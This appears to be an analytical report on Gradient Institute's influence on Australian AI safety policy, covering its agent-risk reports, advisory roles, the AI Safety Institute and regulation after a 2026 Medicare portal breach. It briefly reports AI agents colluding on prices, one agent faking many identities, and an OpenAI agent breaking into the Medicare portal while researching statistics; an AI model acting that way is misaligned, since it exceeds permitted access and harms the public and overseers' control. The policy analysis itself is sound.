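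Strategic failures arise when agents serve parties with different interests. For instance, two pricing agents can learn to match each other's price increases without being told to collude. The last type of failure affects the shared environment, as when one agent poses as many agents to inflate its reputation.

An organisation that governs all the agents can require structured messages, use a mix of models, or return the system to an earlier state. Detecting collusion between companies requires them to share monitoring data. Countering false identities on the open internet requires common identity systems, which are not yet widely established.

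The report identifies who could act on each risk and where nobody can, but makes no policy recommendations, so it can inform regulation without telling officials what to regulate. Gradient Institute owns the copyright in both reports, whereas the Commonwealth owns the 2024 standard. The second report describes its conclusions as its authors' own. Neither the copyright nor this statement shows whether the department could have asked for changes before release.

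Reviewers of the first report came from the UK AI Security Institute, Data61, two universities, three large companies and the New South Wales Government. They also included Simpson-Young and the institute's associates Dolman and Weatherall. Five people, including Simpson-Young and Weatherall, gave detailed feedback on the second report, and ten, including Dolman, advised on industry practice. Such feedback can improve a report but is less independent than anonymous peer review.

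The institute says that the International AI Safety Report of February 2026, a worldwide synthesis of research, refers to the first report, and that the Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity at the University of California, Berkeley, cites it extensively in work on managing the risks of agents. Berkeley's use is the more independent evidence, because the institute helped write and review that edition of the International AI Safety Report. In Australia, the law firm Gilbert + Tobin explained the first report's findings in *When your AI system has a crew of agents on board*, calling the report "world-leading". The institute also says that major Australian organisations, which it does not name, have used the report for governance checklists.

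The second report informed government advice on the day it came out. In *When AI agents interact*, Solomon (2026), a manager at the National AI Centre, drew on it to recommend that businesses evaluate interacting agents together as a system, agree on rules with other organisations before their agents interact, and limit what an agent can access if it deals with unfamiliar parties. Solomon also announced that the centre would publish further guidance on agents.

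### Seats on advisory bodies and standards committees

The institute had seats on 12 advisory boards and working groups in 2025, but only some of these groups dealt with public rules or standards. Those that did included the New South Wales Government's AI Review Committee and the AI committees of Standards Australia, the national standards body. The two working groups on the European Union's code of practice dealt with risk assessment and technical risk mitigation. Staff also contributed to international standards. Other seats were with charities, universities and training bodies, such as the Paul Ramsay Foundation and ANU's computing advisory board. In 2024 Simpson-Young was a member of the temporary AI Expert Group, which the federal government consulted on its proposed mandatory guardrails.

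The institute argues that this work matters because regulators, auditors and courts will rely on technical standards to decide what counts as safe AI, and countries without experts helping to draft them will inherit other people's priorities. Taking part lets the institute see drafts early and object to them, and an invitation usually means that the organisers value its expertise, but other members may ignore its views. In the European working groups, some of the world's largest technology companies also gave their views.

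The impact report identifies no clause in the European code or in an international standard that the institute's staff wrote or changed. Its only evidence that the institute "helped shape" them is that staff participated. A proposal from the institute followed by a matching change in the text would be better evidence of influence.

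## Its influence on the government's decisions about AI safety and regulation

Gradient Institute called for a government body with expertise in AI, and for binding rules on the most capable models, more than two years before the government announced either. Many others wanted the same things, and most of the evidence that the institute's advocacy affected the decisions comes from the institute itself. The advocacy probably strengthened the case for the Australian AI Safety Institute. Its effect on regulation is less clear, because the government first set aside general rules for high-risk AI, then promised binding rules for AI companies after an AI agent broke into a government website.

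Gradient Institute may have asked for things the government would have done anyway. To judge its influence on each decision, it helps to know what the institute asked for and when, how closely the decision matched, who else was asking, and whether any official document credits the institute. The government often credits contributors to guidance in printed acknowledgements. Governments rarely say who persuaded them to create an agency or a law, so in those cases a missing credit is only weak evidence against influence.

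### The Australian AI Safety Institute

The institute first proposed an expert body in July 2023, in response to a government discussion paper on AI regulation. *Safe and Responsible AI in Australia* (McCalman, Caetano and colleagues, 2023) called for the body to help existing regulators deal with AI, advise the government on the technology, and write and possibly enforce rules for developing frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The proposal came before Britain and the United States announced their own AI safety institutes late that year.

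Gradient Institute says it kept making the case, with four submissions in all to the Treasury, the industry department and the Productivity Commission. It also wrote a paper with Good Ancestors, an Australian policy organisation, and the two presented jointly to the industry department in Canberra. In September 2025, about two months before the government's announcement, the institute again asked for a national body, this time to research, monitor and measure AI's capabilities and risks.

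The government announced something close to that last request. Ayres and Charlton said in *Establishment of Australian AI Safety Institute* that the new body would evaluate emerging capabilities, share information and support timely action on risks. The body was less like the 2023 proposal, which combined expert advice with possible enforcement powers. The government later chose a separate regulator for enforcement. The new body's budget averages $7.5 million a year, nearly four times Gradient Institute's income in 2023.

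The match is weaker evidence than it seems, because other groups' proposals fit just as well. Good Ancestors' *Commonwealth Senate inquiry on adopting AI* describes a submission that set out how Australia could establish an AI safety institute to evaluate advanced systems, drive research on frontier safety and work with similar bodies abroad. The Business Council of Australia, the Australian Academy of Technological Sciences and Engineering, and the campaign group Australians for AI Safety had also called for an institute. Support from big business may have mattered more to ministers than another submission from researchers.

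The government also had international reasons to act. In May 2024 Australia signed the Seoul Declaration, whose signatories supported efforts to create or expand AI safety institutes. It then joined an international network of these institutes without having its own. The industry department had to draw on researchers from Gradient Institute and several other organisations for the network's joint tests in 2025, so a permanent body was an obvious solution.

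Australia would therefore probably have set up something similar without Gradient Institute, though perhaps later or with different duties. The institute's most distinctive contribution may have been its work on the joint tests, which helped Australia take part before the country had a safety institute. Gradient Institute says that many organisations contributed and that it "helped make the case". But its own report is also the source for the joint paper and the presentation, and does not describe what officials did with either.

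The new body later chose a Gradient Institute report as its first publication. That choice shows respect for the institute's expertise, but it doesn't show that the institute had persuaded the government to create the body. The institute also stood to gain from the body's creation, because a government body that studies AI risks is a natural client for a nonprofit that does the same.

### Two criticisms of the government's first plan

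Before it wanted rules aimed at AI itself, Gradient Institute argued that regulation should generally govern how AI systems may interact with the outside world, rather than the technology they use. Its *Policy submission on the regulation of AI and automated decision making* summarises this argument, which the institute made in an earlier response to the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet.

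In 2023 McCalman and colleagues kept that view for most AI but made an exception for frontier models. They distinguished the risks of using AI for a particular purpose from risks that arise while a company develops a model, before anyone has decided what to use it for. Their two criticisms of the discussion paper follow from this distinction.

The first concerned ordinary uses of AI. The government was considering sorting systems into risk levels, each with a preset list of controls. But a system may be likely to discriminate unfairly and unlikely to spread misinformation, so a single risk level is a poor guide to the controls it needs. Some systems would lack the right controls, while others would be burdened with useless ones. Companies might also face two overlapping sets of rules, or alter a product just enough to fall outside the legal definition of AI. The institute preferred enforcing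 existing laws, such as those on privacy, discrimination and consumer protection, and updating them where AI created new problems.

The second criticism was that the paper ignored the dangers of frontier models. Developers can make a model more capable by training it with more computing power, but it then also gains abilities that nobody designed. Some could be dangerous, such as helping someone make a chemical weapon or attack a computer network. Tests may miss such an ability, and one of the model's many users may later enter a prompt that brings it out. The critics concluded that governments had to control the risk during development, as they do with medicines and genetically modified organisms.

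They wanted developers to have to demonstrate that a model posed no danger to public safety before releasing it. This is hard to reconcile with their own argument that tests cannot guarantee a model has no dangerous abilities. If they are right, no developer can fully meet that standard, and a strict regulator would have to block every frontier model. A workable law would need to define how much evidence is enough, which they left to future safety standards.

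The institute also wanted international rules. Shortly before the AI Safety Summit in Britain in November 2023, *Gradient Institute policy recommendations for the AI Safety Summit* (Caetano and Simpson-Young, 2023) proposed an international body to set minimum standards for frontier AI and certify that each country's rules met them. The paper said Australia could help broker an agreement because the country had expertise but less commercial interest than the major AI powers. It also warned that the AI companies influencing the summit might steer it towards protecting their market position and avoiding liability.

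### From discussion paper to mandatory guardrails

In January 2024, the Australian Government's *Safe and Responsible AI in Australia Consultation, Interim Response* raised the possibility of mandatory guardrails for high-risk uses of AI, and a detailed proposal followed later that year. According to Good Ancestors' *Mandatory Guardrails*, the government proposed to use a set of principles to identify high-risk AI and to apply ten guardrails to those who develop or deploy it. In the proposal, the government also recognised that AI could cause catastrophic harm, and it discussed loss of control and accidents involving AI agents.

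This partly addressed the institute's second criticism, since the government now acknowledged the risks of frontier models. It did less to address the first. Principles allow more attention to context than fixed risk levels do, but the same ten guardrails would still have applied to very different systems.

Simpson-Young had two opportunities to influence policy during this period. In May 2024 he appeared for 45 minutes before a Senate committee to give evidence on the opportunities and effects of AI, according to Gradient Institute's *Bill Simpson-Young presents to Senate committee* (2024). Good Ancestors and Harmony Intelligence also gave evidence. The committee published its report, the Australian Senate's *Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2024), that November, but the government did not have to follow its advice. His seat on the AI Expert Group probably mattered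 more because that group's subject was the guardrails, though it is unclear what, if anything, he changed.

### The dispute with the Productivity Commission

The guardrails soon met opposition inside government. In August 2025 the Productivity Commission, which advises the government on economic policy, published three draft recommendations on AI:

- Governments should finish reviewing existing laws for gaps that AI exposes.
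- They should pass laws specific to AI only as a last resort, where they cannot adapt existing rules and where rules that apply to any technology would not work.
- The federal government should pause the mandatory guardrails until the reviews are complete.

Gradient Institute's *Advanced AI Demands More than the Standard Regulatory Playbook* (2025) called these recommendations "fundamentally flawed". The institute's argument had four steps:

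1. Replace "AI" in the recommendations with a new form of transport, and the principles would still make sense. The Commission was therefore treating AI as an ordinary technology.
2. That approach rests on three assumptions. AI will change slowly enough for legal reviews to keep up, existing regulators and courts can understand it well enough to judge its risks, and they can manage those risks mainly by looking at each use.
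3. Evidence in the International AI Safety Report 2025 undermines all three for the most advanced systems. Progress could be extremely rapid, people use the systems for tasks nobody anticipated, and even the developers understand little of how their models work internally.
4. The government should therefore invest first in a national body that can study advanced AI and help it make policy under deep uncertainty.

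The argument is strongest on expertise, because a regulator without technical staff cannot easily judge a system that its own developers do not fully understand. The argument is less effective against the Commission's caution about new laws. If nobody can predict how AI will develop, lawmakers may easily write the wrong rules, and the institute itself warned against regulating "prematurely".

The institute objected that pausing the guardrails meant assuming that waiting was safe, but it did not ask the government to proceed with them. It said the most urgent step for advanced AI was "not necessarily to impose broad, mandatory regulations today". Two years earlier, it had wanted urgent rules on frontier AI development. The two positions are compatible if the government needs expertise before it can write good rules, but the institute had postponed its more demanding proposal.

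The government then gave each side some of what it wanted. It created the AI Safety Institute, as Gradient Institute had asked, but did not turn the guardrails into law. In *Keep Australians safe*, the safety chapter of the government's 2025 National AI Plan, the Department of Industry, Science and Resources promises to "update and introduce targeted laws where needed". This approach is close to the Commission's and to what Gradient Institute had recommended in 2023 for ordinary uses of AI. The government did not introduce the rules on frontier development that Gradient Institute had requested.

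It is unclear whether the Commission's final report took up any of the institute's criticisms. If the Commission began treating advanced AI separately from other kinds, that would suggest the institute had some influence, though other critics might have prompted the change.

### The AI Safety Forum

The institute also tries to influence policy by bringing people together. The AI Safety Forum in July 2026 was large enough to put officials in touch with far more expertise than the institute's small staff could offer. Such an event can also help researchers and campaigners agree on what to ask for.

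That same month the government moved back towards regulation. *Labor signals stronger approach to AI risks* (2026), by the independent member of parliament Kate Chaney, reports that Charlton said the government was considering new regulatory powers and stronger enforcement. Soon afterwards, in *AI in Australia's interests*, Albanese, Ayres and Charlton announced Australian standards for AI. A new Office of AI in the prime minister's department would draft them, and the government expected to introduce legislation in early 2027, according to Information Age's *Govt to introduce AI data centre laws in policy pivot*. The standards would also cover energy use by data centres and payment for creative work.

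Governments usually prepare announcements of this size well in advance, so the timing is weak evidence that the forum changed anything. A proposal that officials traced to a discussion at the forum would be stronger evidence.

### The Medicare breach and the plan for a regulator

A data breach soon gave the government a stronger reason to regulate AI companies. On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI agent researching health statistics broke into a data portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. White reports in *Global AI cybersecurity concerns face new twist following Australia Medicare portal breach* that OpenAI informed the responsible department by email on 10 September. Albanese made the breach public later that month and ordered a rapid review.

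A joint parliamentary committee on AI, set up in August, also considered the breach. In October it advised the government to place independent experts inside leading AI companies to report safety findings and incidents, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026). It also wanted companies to give security agencies early access to new models as a condition of training them in Australia. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told the committee that the company would support mandatory reporting of similar incidents.

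On 10 November Albanese announced that the government would legislate for a regulator and binding duties on frontier AI companies. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), a blog post that draws on government releases and news reports, lists six duties under consideration:

- maintain security controls throughout development and deployment
- identify and manage serious risks from their models
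- notify the government rapidly of incidents
- allow independent evaluation of their models
- maintain and publish safety and security frameworks
- respond to updated standards and rules as the technology changes

Albanese presented security controls, incident notification and independent evaluation as firm requirements, according to Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026). The regulator would be able to enforce significant penalties. The government plans to introduce the bill in 2027, so the requirements may still change.

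The government accepted all 18 of the rapid review's recommendations on the same day, but this does not always commit it to a new law. Recommendation 3 is to "consider" mandatory reporting of AI safety incidents within set times. Recommendation 4 is to explore ways to encourage prompt reports, including of near misses, for example by protecting those who disclose them. Recommendation 8 is to consider changes to criminal law, such as penalties for the worst breaches of regulation and an offence of failing to take reasonable steps to prevent an AI model from doing harm. The review's brief also covered how agencies share information during an incident and how to strengthen government networks.

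Much of the November plan resembles what Gradient Institute had requested in 2023.

| What the institute asked for in July 2023 | What the government had announced by November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Rules for developing frontier models, as well as for using them | Security controls during both development and deployment |
| Proof from developers that a model is safe to release | Independent evaluation and risk management, but no announced approval step before release |
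| Safety standards that can change quickly | A duty to respond to updated standards |
| Ways to check compliance, such as registration and disclosure | Independent evaluation and published safety frameworks |
| Enforcement, possibly through licences and liability | A regulator with significant penalties, and possibly new criminal offences |
| An expert body to advise the government | The Australian AI Safety Institute |
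| Australian leadership on international rules | Work on a common global approach to incident reporting |

The institute therefore asked early for several measures that the government later adopted. But the plan came three years after the request, and the breach is a much more immediate explanation. In 2023 the institute did not request mandatory incident reporting, the measure most directly connected with the breach. The plan is also closer to the institute's 2023 position than to its position in September 2025, when it put scientific capacity ahead of broad mandatory rules.

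Others pressed for tougher rules nearer the time, including Toby Walsh, an Australian AI researcher. He argued that the people in charge of AI companies should be criminally liable, because the companies are too rich for fines to deter them. The joint committee's final report, delivered later in November, made more than 40 recommendations, according to Dynamic Business' *Parliament wants Australia to go its own way on AI*. Telecompaper's *Australian AI committee backs data centre investment and local compute* reports that these included conditions on companies that train advanced models in Australia.

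It is unclear whether Gradient Institute gave evidence to the committee or advised the rapid review. The review's *Terms of Reference*, which the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet issued on 24 September, lists only government bodies as participants and does not mention public submissions.

Gradient Institute may have had some indirect influence on the review through the Australian AI Safety Institute, which took part in it. The AI Safety Institute had published a Gradient Institute report a month before the review began, and its staff may have drawn on that report. The government released the review's recommendations but not the findings behind them, so outsiders cannot check what evidence the reviewers used.
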